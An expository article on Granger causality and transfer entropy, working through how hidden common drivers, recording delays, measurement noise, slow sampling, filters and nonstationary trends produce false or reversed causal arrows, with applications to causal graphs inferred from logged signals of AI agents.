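# Granger causality under nonstationarity, and what its failures mean for causal graphs of AI systems

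## What Granger's test asks and what it assumes

Granger causality is a statistical criterion for deciding, from recordings alone, whether one signal influences another. A signal X *Granger-causes* a signal Y if adding X's past to the past of Y and of any other signals in the analysis improves the prediction of Y. The econometrician Clive Granger developed the criterion in the 1960s for economic data. Neuroscientists, climate researchers and physicists later adopted it, largely because it requires no experiment.

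Suppose an engineer logs two internal signals of an AI agent at every step, one from the component that stores memories and one from the component that chooses actions. An algorithm analyzes the log and draws an arrow from memory to action. Many such algorithms use Granger's comparison of predictions or a close relative of it, so whether the arrow shows influence depends on what that comparison measures and whether the log meets its assumptions.

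### Wiener's idea and Granger's definition

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had the idea first, in a 1956 chapter on the theory of prediction. *Computational Intelligence approaches to causality detection* (Hlaváčková-Schindler and Verdes, 2007) gives a version of his definition in which one signal is causal to another if its past lets us predict the other better than we could without it. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) quotes the applications Wiener had in mind. One was to compare the temperature at nine in the morning in Boston with the temperature at the same hour in Albany, which lies to the west. Weather there generally moves from west to east, and coefficients computed in both directions would let us check this. Another was to study brain waves, where the same coefficients might show which part of the brain drives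 which.

Granger came to the chapter in 1959 on a tip from the physicist Dennis Gabor, and made a testable definition out of it. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, starts from U, which stands for all the information in the universe up to the previous moment. Take the best possible prediction of Y from U, and write σ²(Y | U) for the variance of its error. Then remove X's history from U and predict again. X causes Y if

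$$\sigma^2(Y \mid U) < \sigma^2(Y \mid U - X).$$

So a cause must come before its effect and carry information about the effect that is available nowhere else. Two signals can cause each other, which Granger calls feedback, if the inequality also holds with X and Y exchanged.

Nobody has U, which Granger called the "completely unreal" part of his definition. He replaced it with D, a specified set of recorded series. He also restricted himself to linear predictions and kept error variance as the measure of their accuracy because it is easy to handle. He called what he tested "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". For an AI agent, D is whatever the engineers chose to log. Granger warned that leaving a relevant series out of D can produce spurious causality, and that recording too infrequently can distort the result.

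Hendry (2017) argues in *Granger Causality* that replacing U with D greatly weakens the test. In his view, adding lags of a variable to a model and checking whether they are significant tests relevance within the chosen set, and cannot reveal causality unless someone can prove that the set is the whole universe of variables. He complains that studies nevertheless keep announcing Granger causality from models with two variables. Granger's own wording is more modest than this practice, since he still makes a claim, but only relative to D, and new data can overturn it. But people tend to omit "relative to D" once they draw the result as an arrow in a diagram.

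### Stationarity

Granger's definition covers only *stationary* series, whose mean, variance and lagged correlations do not change over time. He restricted it this way because the error variances in a nonstationary series depend on when they are measured, so X may cause Y in March but not in June. One could define causality separately for each moment, but Granger did not pursue this, writing that it "takes us further away from testable definitions".

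A single record contains each moment only once, and nobody can estimate a variance from one observation, so the analyst averages over time. That average describes the system only if the system behaves the same way throughout. Neuroscientists can sometimes get around this by repeating an experiment. Ding, Chen and Bressler point out in *Granger Causality* that, with enough trials, each one needs to be only a single time point longer than the number of lags in the model. Economists have only one history, and causal relations can change within it. In Hendry's example, monetary movements determined interest rates in the participating countries under the gold standard, while under floating exchange rates interest rates can affect the flows of currency, so a single arrow fitted to both periods would describe neither. Many economic series also have a *unit root*, meaning that shocks to them never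 die out, which makes them nonstationary. An agent that is still learning while its behavior is being logged is unlikely to be stationary either.

The test also requires the signals to be partly random, which is less well known. Granger considered two series that each grow by a fixed amount at every step, but at different rates. The first can be predicted perfectly from its own past or from the second. Its own past leaves no error for the second to reduce, so he saw no way to decide whether the second causes the first. By his definition, a fully predictable series has no causes outside its own past, which he admitted may offend common sense.

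### Two regressions and a ratio

In practice the test compares two linear regressions. The short one predicts Y from its own last L values:

$$Y_t = a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} a_k Y_{t-k} + e_t$$

The long one adds the last L values of X:

$$Y_t = a'_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} b_k X_{t-k} + u_t$$

Statisticians call these regressions nested, because setting every b to zero turns the long one into the short one. The null hypothesis, that X does not Granger-cause Y, is that every b is in fact zero. On the data used for fitting, the long regression can never do worse, since it has more coefficients to adjust. The F test checks whether it does better by more than luck would explain. With N usable time points, and with S for the sum of squared errors,

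$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{short}} - S_{\text{long}})/L}{S_{\text{long}}/(N - 2L - 1)}.$$

A large F counts against the null hypothesis.

The analyst has to choose L, the number of lags. EViews' *Granger Causality*, a page from a statistics package's manual, recommends using too many lags rather than too few, because the theory concerns all past information. If a regression with too few lags omits part of Y's own relevant past, X's past may stand in for the missing part and look like a cause. Ding and colleagues choose the number with criteria that weigh fit against the number of coefficients, then check that the remaining errors look like pure noise.

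A system simple enough to solve by hand, adapted from one in Granger's paper, shows the arithmetic. Let X be pure noise with variance 1, and let

$$Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where ε is independent noise, also with variance 1. Y's own past is useless here, because each value of Y consists of fresh noise. The short regression therefore leaves an error variance equal to the whole variance of Y, 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The long regression knows X's last value and leaves only ε, with variance 1. Suppose 100 usable time points give squared errors that sum to 125 and 100. With one lag, F = 25 / (100/97) = 24.25, against a threshold of about 3.9 at the five percent level, and the test reports an arrow from X to Y. In the other direction Y's past does nothing for the prediction of X, the two error variances are equal, and no arrow appears except by chance.

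F depends on both the strength of a link and the length of the record. If the example had only 20 time points with the same proportions, F would fall to 4.25, just below the threshold for a sample that small. With 10,000 time points, a 0.1% improvement would give an F of about 10, well above the threshold. Software logs are often very long, so significance alone is little evidence that a link in them is strong.

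John Geweke, another econometrician, proposed a measure in 1982 that does not grow with the record. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(e_t)}{\operatorname{var}(u_t)}$$

In the example, G is ln 1.25, or about 0.22, and it is zero in the reverse direction. Geweke also showed that the total linear dependence between two signals is the sum of G from X to Y, G from Y to X, and an instantaneous term for correlation between the two prediction errors at the same moment. The instantaneous term has no direction. Ding and colleagues suggest that it may come from outside the pair, for instance from an input that drives both signals at once.

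These tests measure how well a model fits the data used to estimate it. Granger came to prefer testing forecasts of data kept out of the fitting. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) asked whether advertising makes people spend more. Firms often set advertising budgets by their sales, so a correlation between the two could reflect causation in either direction. The economists built one model of each series from its own past and another from both pasts, then compared the models' one-step forecasts for a later period that they had not used for fitting. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumption, and they found some evidence that consumption causes advertising. They argued that forecasts of unseen data are closer to the spirit of Granger's definition than a good fit is. Such forecasts are also a harder test,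 because a relation that held only in the fitting period will not improve them.

### Adding other signals

With two signals the test cannot separate a direct link from one that passes through a third. The remedy is to put the third signal, Z, into both regressions. The conditional measure is

$$G_{X \to Y \mid Z} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance of } Y \text{ given the pasts of } Y \text{ and } Z}{\text{error variance of } Y \text{ given the pasts of } Y, Z \text{ and } X}.$$

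Fitting such equations for every signal at once gives a *vector autoregression*, a linear model that predicts each signal from the recent past of all of them.

Ding and colleagues showed the difference on simulated data. In one system, X influenced Z and Z influenced Y, with no direct link from X to Y. The other system added a weak direct link. They generated 500 runs of 100 time points from each. The two-signal analysis found nearly the same strong influence from X to Y in both systems. When they conditioned on Z, the influence almost vanished in the system without the direct link and stayed clearly above zero in the other.

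They then applied the method to electrical recordings from the cortex of two monkeys that were holding down a lever. In one monkey, the two-signal test gave an arrow from the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, to a parietal area called 7a. Conditioning on another parietal area, 7b, made that arrow nonsignificant. This is consistent with the anatomy, since the known pathway runs through 7b and no direct one is known. An arrow from the somatosensory to the motor cortex also weakened after conditioning but remained significant.

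Conditioning can also reveal a link that a two-signal test misses. Suppose X is again noise with variance 1. Z copies X with a delay of one step and adds its own noise. Y then takes in half of Z, subtracts half of the X value that Z copied, and adds its own noise. The two contributions from X cancel, so the two-signal measure is exactly zero. If every noise term has variance 1, adding the past of X to a model that already includes the past of Z lowers the error variance for Y from 1.125 to 1, so the conditional measure is about 0.12. Whether X Granger-causes Y therefore depends on which other signals the analysis includes.

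### Transfer entropy

Linear regression works badly for some signals, such as an agent's choice among five tools, which is a category rather than a quantity. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, judged linear predictors inadequate for discrete data and replaced them with conditional independence. Under this definition, X does not cause Y if Y is independent of X's past given Y's own past. This drops the assumption of linearity but keeps the rest of Granger's idea.

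*Transfer entropy* measures how far a pair of signals departs from that independence. It is the information, in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), that X's past adds about Y's next value once Y's past is known. The definition in Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, amounts to

$$T_{X \to Y} = \sum p(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}) \, \log \frac{p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)})}{p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)})},$$

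where the superscripts mean the last k values of Y and the last l values of X. If X adds nothing, the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. Schreiber noted that one can exclude a known common driver by adding it to the conditions on both probabilities.

One of his examples shows a dependence that the linear test can miss. He simulated a row of 100 units in which each unit received input only from the neighbour on one side, and recorded each unit as a 0 or a 1. Under weak coupling, a unit was slightly more likely to be 0 at the next step if it currently matched that neighbour, and 1 if it did not. The neighbour's state therefore helps predict the unit's next state only in combination with the unit's own current state, and a regression that merely adds its terms together will not detect this. Transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and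 consistent with zero in the other direction.

For signals whose joint distribution is Gaussian, the extra generality buys nothing. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that

$$G_{X \to Y} = 2\,T_{X \to Y}$$

when T is in nats, and that the same holds with other signals in the conditions. The reason is short. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Transfer entropy is a difference between two entropies, so the constants cancel and half of Geweke's log ratio remains. In the worked example above, T is about 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits.

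Because the two measures are equivalent for Gaussian variables, a weakness of one is also a weakness of the other. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses this equivalence to conclude that correlation between signals, which reduces the Granger measure, also reduces transfer entropy. Outside the Gaussian case, a nonzero Granger measure still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be positive when the linear Granger measure is zero.

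The linear measure is more convenient. Barnett and colleagues point out that when there is no influence, its estimate follows a known distribution, the chi-squared, in large samples. They knew of no such general result for transfer entropy, and simple ways of estimating it often fail to converge on the right value. Researchers who use transfer entropy therefore usually judge significance against *surrogates*, copies of the data altered to destroy the link being tested.

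### Prediction, wiring and intervention

An arrow from X to Y can mean at least three things: that X's past helps predict Y, that a direct path carries X's output to Y (such as a nerve fibre, or a line of code in which one component reads another), or that changing X would change Y. Granger's test addresses only the first, which can be true even when the other two are false.

In Wiener's weather example, the temperature in Albany may well help to predict the temperature in Boston, but only because the same air passes over one city and then the other. Warming the air around the Albany thermometer would not change the temperature in Boston. In the simulated chain from X through Z to Y, X predicts Y and changing X would change Y, but only through Z.

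Transfer entropy can also miss a causal link. In another of Schreiber's simulations, where each unit again read its neighbour, the whole row settled at one coupling strength into a regular alternation between two states. Each unit's own past then predicted it perfectly, so transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considers zero the correct result, which it is for a measure of information transfer. But the units were still coupled, and the equation that drives the row implies that a push to one unit would have altered the next.

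Even where all three readings hold, Geweke's measure depends on how much X varies as well as on how strongly X affects Y. In the worked example, raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.5 a step later. If X fluctuates twice as widely, its variance rises from 1 to 4, but a one-unit increase in X still raises Y by 0.5. The error variance when predicting Y from its own past rises to 2, and Geweke's measure triples, from 0.22 to 0.69. Someone comparing the two recordings might conclude that the connection had grown stronger, although only the variance of X had changed.

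Learning what a change in X would do requires making the change. Amblard and Michel describe such an *intervention* as freezing one system and measuring the influence on another, and they contrast it with Granger's approach, which only conditions on what happened without intervention. Barnett and colleagues, who advocate the measure, agree that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure. An engineer with access to an AI agent's internals can often run this experiment, so a Granger arrow is an easier substitute for it, whereas economists can rarely intervene and usually have no better evidence.

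### From many tests to a graph

A *learned causal graph* is a set of components joined by arrows of influence that an algorithm has inferred from recorded data. The simplest method is to run the two-signal test on every ordered pair and draw an arrow wherever the result is significant. EViews runs its regressions on all possible pairs in this way. With 20 signals there are 380 ordered pairs, so a five percent threshold would produce about 19 arrows on average even if no signal influenced any other and every assumption held. A stricter threshold lowers that number, but it does not remove arrows that reflect real, indirect prediction. Those arrows can be numerous. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derived exact results for tree-shaped networks, where transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning yields many links that do not exist.

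Conditioning every test on all the other signals can remove spurious links caused by those signals, but it requires estimating many coefficients. With 20 signals and five lags, each equation has 100 predictors, which makes 2,000 coefficients across all 20 equations. On a short record, the estimates become so uncertain that the tests miss real links.

PCMCI, which the climate researcher Jakob Runge and colleagues developed in the late 2010s, searches instead for a small set of conditioning variables that is good enough. In the first stage, the algorithm takes the past values of all signals as candidate causes of each signal and discards those that show no dependence on the target. It then retests each remaining candidate while conditioning on the strongest other candidate, then the strongest two, and so on, and discards any whose link disappears. This usually leaves a short list of candidate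 parents for each signal. In the second stage, the algorithm tests each possible arrow from X at a given lag to Y now, while conditioning on the parents of both X and Y. Including the parents of X matters because slow signals resemble their own past, which can make two unrelated signals seem related. Each test can use linear partial correlation or a measure of conditional information close to transfer entropy.

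Each arrow in the finished graph thus comes from a Granger-type comparison with a carefully chosen D. The search can choose only among recorded signals, so standard PCMCI assumes that the log contains every common driver. It also pools the whole record, which assumes that the links stay the same throughout. If the agent was learning during the recording, choosing better conditioning signals will not by itself correct for changes in the links.

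## Hidden common drivers, unequal delays and imperfect measurement

Granger's test can report a false arrow even when every signal is stationary and the record is arbitrarily long. Granger gave two of the reasons in his 1969 paper, in a discussion of what he called instantaneous causality, where the present value of one series improves the estimate of the present value of another. He suggested that it often appears because someone recorded the data too slowly or left out a variable that matters. Suppose Y acts on X one time unit later, but the data contain only every second reading. The readings that would have shown the delay are missing, so the two series seem to move together. Granger thought that in many economic situations this apparent instantaneous causality would disappear with more frequent recording.

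Missing variables and slow recording can produce directed links that look just like real ones. They can also produce instantaneous links, but these have no direction, so they are hard to mistake for arrows.

### A hidden driver with two delays

A *common driver* is a third variable that influences two signals and so makes one predict the other. A few lines of arithmetic cover the simplest case. Let Z be white noise with variance 1, meaning that no value of Z helps to predict any other. Z reaches X after one step and Y after two:

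$$X_t = Z_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad Y_t = Z_{t-2} + u_t,$$

where e and u are independent white noise, also with variance 1. X has no effect on Y. Someone who could reach in and set X to any value would leave Y exactly as it was.

Y's own past is useless for predicting Y, because each value of Y consists of a fresh value of Z and a fresh value of u. The short regression therefore leaves the whole variance of Y, which is 1 + 1 = 2. Now add X's past. The last value of X is

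$$X_{t-1} = Z_{t-2} + e_{t-1},$$

which contains the very value of Z that is about to reach Y. Its covariance with Y is 1 and its variance is 2, so the best coefficient is 1/2 and the error variance falls by 1²/2, to 1.5. Earlier values of X contain earlier values of Z and do not help. Geweke's measure is

$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{2}{1.5} = \ln \frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29.$$

The real link worked out earlier, in which Y took in half of X, scored only 0.22. Z always reaches X before it reaches Y, so Y's past contains no information about the next value of X. The reverse measure is therefore zero, and the result is a one-way arrow from X to Y that doesn't look suspicious.

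If the log includes Z, the arrow disappears. Both regressions then contain the relevant value of Z, so the error variance is 1 with or without X and the conditional measure is ln 1 = 0. *Causality Networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2014) gives the same system as an example and says there is no general fix when Z is unobserved.

It is easy to see why there can't be one. If all the noise is Gaussian, X and Y have exactly the same joint distribution as a pair in which X really does drive Y, through

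$$Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + v_t,$$

where X is white noise with variance 2 and v is white noise with variance 1.5. Every variance and every lagged correlation agrees. No analysis of these two recordings alone can tell the two systems apart, however sophisticated the method and however long the record.

This result depends on the unequal delays. If Z reached X and Y at the same step, both Granger measures would be zero, and the whole 0.29 would move into Geweke's instantaneous term. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) confirms this in simulations, where the test statistic followed its usual null distribution only when hidden inputs arrived simultaneously.

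But equal delays are safe only if Z is white noise. Suppose instead that each value of Z is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, with the variance of Z still 1. X and Y both receive Z at the same time, each with its own added noise of variance 1, so they are two noisy copies of one predictable signal. Using both copies gives a better estimate of Z's past values than using one, and therefore a better forecast of its next value. Adding X's past to Y's own past reduces the error variance of the forecast of Y from 1.6 to about 1.52. Adding Y's past does the same for X, so the test produces arrows in both directions.

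A hidden common driver is more likely to produce two-way arrows than a one-way arrow. Chattopadhyay considers one-way spurious causation unlikely in physical systems, and Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, cites simulations by the economist Christopher Sims in which two series with a common cause more often showed mutual influence than influence in one direction. Maziarz complains that some researchers still misinterpret such results. Two-way arrows between economic series that share a trend, or between software components that read the same prompt, may likewise reflect a common cause.

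### A late recording of the cause

The delays in the common-driver example belonged to the system. A delay can also come from the instrument, and then it can turn a real arrow around. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations, and Subsampling*, give a short example. Let X be white noise that drives Y with a delay of two steps:

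$$Y_t = X_{t-2} + u_t.$$

Now suppose the instrument recording X runs three steps late, so the record at time t shows the value from time t − 3. The effect of X then appears in the record of Y one step before X appears in its own record. Y's last value predicts the next recorded value of X, and the recorded past of X no longer predicts Y.

If both noise variances are 1, Geweke's measure from X to Y is ln 2, or about 0.69, on recordings made without delay. On the late recording, the measure is also ln 2, but from Y to X, which is the wrong direction.

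A lag of one step would have left the direction unchanged, and a lag of two would have made the link appear instantaneous. The arrow reverses when the cause's extra recording lag exceeds the time the influence takes to act. Extra delay on the effect cannot reverse the arrow, because it only makes the effect appear later. Brain scans that track blood flow are a well-known case, because blood flow responds late. A software log could have the same defect if it stamped entries with the time of writing, and one component wrote its entries immediately while another wrote them in batches.

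### Noise on the driving signal

Measurement noise weakens a link, and it can also add an arrow in the opposite direction. Anderson and colleagues credit a 1978 article by Newbold with discovering this second effect, and they worked out when it happens.

Suppose X drives Y, Y does not affect X, and X depends partly on its own past. If the recording is perfect, adding Y's past to X's past does not improve the prediction of X's next value, because Y's past holds only a less precise version of the same information.

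If the recording of X is noisy, the recorded past no longer shows exactly where X was. Y responded to the true X, not the noisy record, so Y's past contains some information about the true X that the record has lost. Including Y's past improves the estimate of where X was, which improves the forecast of where X will be next, so the test yields an arrow from Y to X.

Suppose X has variance 1, with each value equal to 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, and Y is the previous value of X plus noise with variance 1. Without measurement noise, Geweke's measure is 0.47 from X to Y and zero from Y to X. Adding noise with variance 1 to the record of X lowers the forward measure to 0.17 and raises the backward one to 0.013. This spurious backward link is weak, but it would be highly significant in a log of 10,000 steps.

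Noise on Y alone creates no backward arrow, because X is still recorded perfectly and Y adds nothing to the prediction of X. Noise on X also creates none if both X and the noise are white, because then nothing in the past helps to predict the next recorded value. Anderson and colleagues proved that, outside such special cases, noise on the driver does create a backward arrow.

They also proved that when the noise is small, the false improvement in prediction shrinks at least as fast as the square of the noise variance. In the example, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 reduces the backward measure from 0.013 to about 0.0002. So a fairly clean instrument may be good enough if the analyst looks at the size of an arrow as well as its significance.

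These results corrected a 2007 claim by Solo that noise on both signals cannot create an arrow where none existed. Anderson and colleagues traced the disagreement to an unjustified assumption in Solo's proof, and Solo privately confirmed the error to them.

Noise and missing variables are closely related problems. When X is measured with noise, the true X drives both Y and the noisy record of X, but is missing from the data. Granger described a similar case in 1969, in which a signal A drives X and is recorded in two noisy copies. If the data include only X and one of the copies, that copy appears to cause X. He answered that A is the cause, that neither copy is, and that the paradox disappears once the data include A. A convenient proxy logged in place of a component's actual output is like one of those copies.

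### Slow sampling, averages and filters

Granger also warned that with a long enough sampling period "a simple causal mechanism can appear to be a feedback mechanism". A small system shows how. Let

$$X_t = 0.5\,X_{t-3} + w_t, \qquad Y_t = X_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where both noise terms have variance 1. X drives Y, and Y does nothing to X. At the full sampling rate, Geweke's measure is 0.76 from X to Y and zero from Y to X.

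If we keep only the even-numbered steps, we lose X at step 7, which we need to predict X at step 10. But we still have Y at step 8, which contains X at step 7. Y's past now helps predict X only because we dropped the better predictor. On the thinned record, the measure is 0.13 from X to Y and 0.11 from Y to X. An analyst who saw only these numbers would probably conclude that the two signals influence each other about equally.

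Thinning does not always create a backward arrow. If each value of X depended only on the one before, the last recorded value of X would still summarize everything relevant, and no such arrow would appear. But Anderson and colleagues, again contradicting Solo, showed that thinning can create one in general. In their counterexample, a one-way system acquires a backward arrow when the analyst keeps only every second reading.

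Economic figures are often totals or averages over a month or quarter, which mix readings instead of dropping them. Suppose X drives Y one step later, and each record is the sum of two steps. Some of X's effect on Y then falls within the same period as its cause and looks instantaneous. A false arrow from Y to X can also appear. If X depends on its own last value, predicting it requires knowing how X ended the period, but X's total doesn't show how much came early and how much late. Y responded to the early part, so Y's total helps separate the two and therefore helps predict X.

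Economists have found both kinds of distortion. Maziarz reports that McCrorie and Chambers concluded that economic processes sampled too rarely will show influence in both directions even when the real relation is one-way. Harvey and Stock found no Granger causality in a continuous-time model of money and income, but a significant relation in quarterly data. If the reporting period can change whether money is found to Granger-cause income, a published arrow between the two means little unless the period is stated.

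Filtering is less dangerous, within limits. In 2011 Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth claimed that Granger causality is "fully invariant under the application of an arbitrary invertible filter". Anderson and colleagues showed that this is too strong. If X does not Granger-cause Y, the filtered signals keep that property as long as two conditions hold:

- The filtered Y depends only on present and past values of Y. (The filtered X may mix in values of Y without creating an arrow from X to Y.)
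- Someone could undo the filter using only present and past values. Engineers call such a filter minimum phase.

A delay reversed the arrow above, and a pure delay violates the second condition because undoing it requires future values. The guarantee also doesn't cover a centred moving average, which puts later readings into earlier entries.

If X and Y are unrelated white-noise signals, a filter can mix them by adding half of X's previous value to the record of Y. The filter is invertible, but the result is identical to the system with a real link from X to Y and a Granger causality measure of 0.22. A filter that subtracts the right amount of X from Y makes a real link disappear.

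### A shared signal in the brains of flies

Cohen and Tsuchiya (2018), in *The Effect of Common Signals on Power, Coherence and Granger Causality*, looked for such mixing in electrical recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies. They used a row of electrodes only 25 micrometres apart, with a reference electrode in the thorax. Each channel records the activity near its own electrode minus the activity at the reference, so any electrical activity in the thorax enters every channel at the same instant.

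The researchers measured *coherence*, the strength of the linear relation between two signals at each frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between adjacent electrodes it was close to 1 at low frequencies and levelled off at around 0.8 at high ones. Nobody had reported coherence above 100 hertz in flies, so communication between brain areas was an implausible explanation for the high-frequency values. Even electrodes 175 to 325 micrometres apart had a coherence of about 0.5 at high frequencies. Under some simplifying assumptions, this implies that local brain activity had only about 0.41 times the power of the shared signal.

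Cohen and Tsuchiya then split the dependence between channels into a lagged part, which is Granger causality in both directions combined, and an instantaneous part. Most of the dependence was instantaneous, as expected if a signal reached all the electrodes at the same time. But the lagged part was distorted too. Below 50 hertz, Granger causality was lower between adjacent electrodes than between electrodes more than 50 micrometres apart, which Cohen and Tsuchiya considered physiologically very doubtful.

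In their simulations, adding a shared signal to a system with a real one-way link lowered the Granger measure. Adding it to two unconnected signals left the measure near zero and raised the instantaneous part. This shared signal therefore hid real influence more than it created false influence. A shared signal that is predictable from its own past would be worse, because it produces arrows in both directions, as the two noisy copies of Z did.

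The standard fix is re-referencing, which here means subtracting the neighbouring electrode's signal from each electrode's own. If the thorax signal is the same in both channels, it cancels. Afterwards, high-frequency coherence dropped to nearly zero for most pairs, and Granger causality became stronger between nearby electrodes than between distant ones. The evidence that the fix worked is that the results became plausible, since the flies' true wiring is unknown at this scale.

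Re-referencing can also introduce a new shared signal. For example, electrode 1 minus electrode 2 and electrode 2 minus electrode 3 both contain electrode 2. For pairs like this, coherence increased with frequency, and the instantaneous part accounted for the increase. Even for pairs 50 micrometres apart that had no electrode in common, the instantaneous part made up roughly 40 to 60 percent of the dependence, which could mean some shared signal remained.

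### Other repairs and what they assume

Conditioning on Z completely removed the false arrow in the common-driver example, but only because the log contained Z itself. If the log instead contains a copy of Z with noise of variance 1, conditioning reduces the measure for the false arrow from 0.29 to only 0.12, and a longer record doesn't reduce it further. *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors* (2019) examines three-signal tests on noisy data and warns of both false links and missed ones. Often there is no recording of the common driver to condition on, and the fly researchers, for example, had no separate recording of the thorax.

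Time reversal is a check that takes little computation and needs no extra signal. The analyst runs the test on the data and again on the same data in reverse order, then compares the results. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (Winkler, Panknin and colleagues, 2015) explains why this exposes mixing. If two recordings are different mixtures of the same independent sources, the correlation between X now and Y three steps later equals the correlation between Y now and X three steps later. Reversing the data only swaps these two equal correlations, so any Granger measure stays the same. An arrow that is unchanged by reversal is therefore suspect, because mixing could have produced it.

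Reversing the data for a real one-way link, by contrast, always lowers the net measure, which is G from X to Y minus G from Y to X. In the earlier example, Y is half of X's last value plus noise, and the net measure is 0.22. In the reversed data, Y comes first and helps to predict X, so the net measure is −0.22. The error variance falls from 1 to 0.8 for X and rises from 1 to 1.25 for Y, so the product of the two stays at 1. This is a special case of the main step in the proof by Winkler and colleagues, which shows that reversal preserves the determinant of the error covariance matrix. If X becomes easier to predict, Y must therefore become harder to predict.

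The proof assumes a linear system, one-way influence, and prediction errors that are uncorrelated between the two signals. With feedback, the method can at best give the net direction of influence. In simulations with 2,000 time points each, the ordinary test often found influence between mixtures of independent signals, while the version based on the difference between the two runs almost never did. That version detected real links about as often as the ordinary net measure.

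The check did not help against a hidden common driver, and the common-driver example shows why it couldn't. The net measure there is 0.29 forwards and −0.29 backwards, so the false arrow passes by a wider margin than the real link does. When the cause is recorded late, the reversed arrow passes for the same reason.

Other methods try to account for the hidden variable. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* proposes a corrected test statistic and reports that it is robust to hidden inputs with unequal delays. But the Gaussian pair above is indistinguishable from a real link, so any correction that removes its false arrow must also remove the real link's arrow or rely on a further assumption about the hidden input. *Unified Causality Analysis Based on the Degrees of Freedom* (2024) infers direction from the number of variables needed to describe each system's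 state. If X drives Y and a hidden variable drives both, this method detects the link from X to Y but not the hidden variable, which the paper considers impossible to detect without additional knowledge about the systems.

Additional signals can supply some of that knowledge. Suppose the noise e in X comes from a recorded signal W, which feeds X and nothing else. If X drove Y, then W would influence Y through X, and W's past would help to predict Y. In the common-driver example, W on its own is unrelated to Y, even though W drives X and X predicts Y. This is what one would expect if X and Y share a hidden cause. *Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity* (Chicharro and Panzeri, 2014) combines Granger causality with an algorithm called IC*, which searches systematically for patterns like this one and allows for hidden variables.

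The algorithm assumes faithfulness, also called stability, which means that no independence in the data results from parameters that happen to balance. The earlier system in which X's direct and indirect effects on Y cancelled exactly would violate this assumption. The output is also less informative than an ordinary graph, because the algorithm cannot choose between causal structures that produce the same independencies, and when the log contains only two signals it cannot choose at all.

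### Maziarz's objection

Maziarz argues that no result of the Granger test is informative to an investigator who has no prior knowledge of the phenomenon, because every possible result has several explanations.

A one-way arrow may come from a real influence, a common cause, slow sampling or a nonlinear relation. It may even point backwards because people anticipate events. If firms foresee inflation and stock up beforehand, their purchases will predict inflation without causing it. Two-way arrows may come from an instantaneous relation or a common cause. If the test finds nothing, the influence may be nonlinear or indirect, or there may be none. Maziarz adds that the test fails the people who most want it, because they turn to methods like this precisely when they lack a theory.

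Maziarz criticizes how the test is used, but in a companion paper (Maziarz, 2015) he accepts Granger's definition as philosophically justified. Granger had conceded much of the point in 1988, when he wrote that one considers possible causation only between variables for which the researcher already has some belief that it is likely. Maziarz quotes this in support.

A Granger test result that has several possible explanations is inconclusive, but it can still be evidence of a causal link. Suppose the test produces an arrow for 80 percent of linked pairs and 20 percent of unlinked ones. An arrow then multiplies the odds of a link by four, even though common drivers and bad sampling account for some of the arrows.

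Maziarz is partly right, because the two percentages and the starting odds have to come from outside the test, and someone who knows nothing about the system cannot get them. They also differ between kinds of recording, so an error rate measured on clean, fast recordings is no guide to slow or noisy ones. But few investigators know so little. The fly researchers knew which frequencies were implausible, and from that they could tell that their signals were contaminated. An engineer studying an AI agent often knows far more, including which components can read each other's output and when each one writes to the log.

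## Trends and unit roots in economic series

The false arrows described above all arise with stationary signals. Most economic series are not stationary, since prices, incomes and money stocks climb for decades. Such series can look closely related even when they are unrelated. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive William John Granger*, recall that early users of regression puzzled over a positive correlation between murders in the UK and membership of the Church of England. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule traced such "nonsense correlations" to nonstationarity. He found that standard tests on unrelated random walks gave false positives more than 70 percent of the time. Economists did not heed the warning, and Granger rediscovered the problem half a century later.

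### Granger and Newbold's experiment

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus fresh noise. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long. Each was a *null pair*, meaning two signals known by construction to have no influence on each other. They regressed one series on the other at the same moment,

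$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_t + e_t,$$

and computed the t statistic, which is the estimated slope divided by its standard error. The usual table calls a t above about 2 significant at the five percent level. If the table were right, the *false-positive rate*, the share of unconnected pairs that a test reports as connected, would be five percent. It was about 75 percent. The average size of t was 4.5, against the 0.8 that the table implies, and Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold should have been 11.2.

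Adding predictors made false positives more common. In regressions of a random walk on one, two, three, four or five unrelated random walks, the joint test was significant in 76, 78, 93, 95 and 96 percent of runs, respectively. With five predictors, the regression appeared to explain 59 percent of the variance on average. Replacing every series with its step-to-step changes reduced the false positive rates to between 2 and 10 percent.

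The t and F tables assume that the errors e are independent from one step to the next. But if the true slope is zero, the error is Y minus a constant, so it is a random walk like Y. Fifty values of a random walk contain far less information than fifty independent values, so the calculated standard error is much too small.

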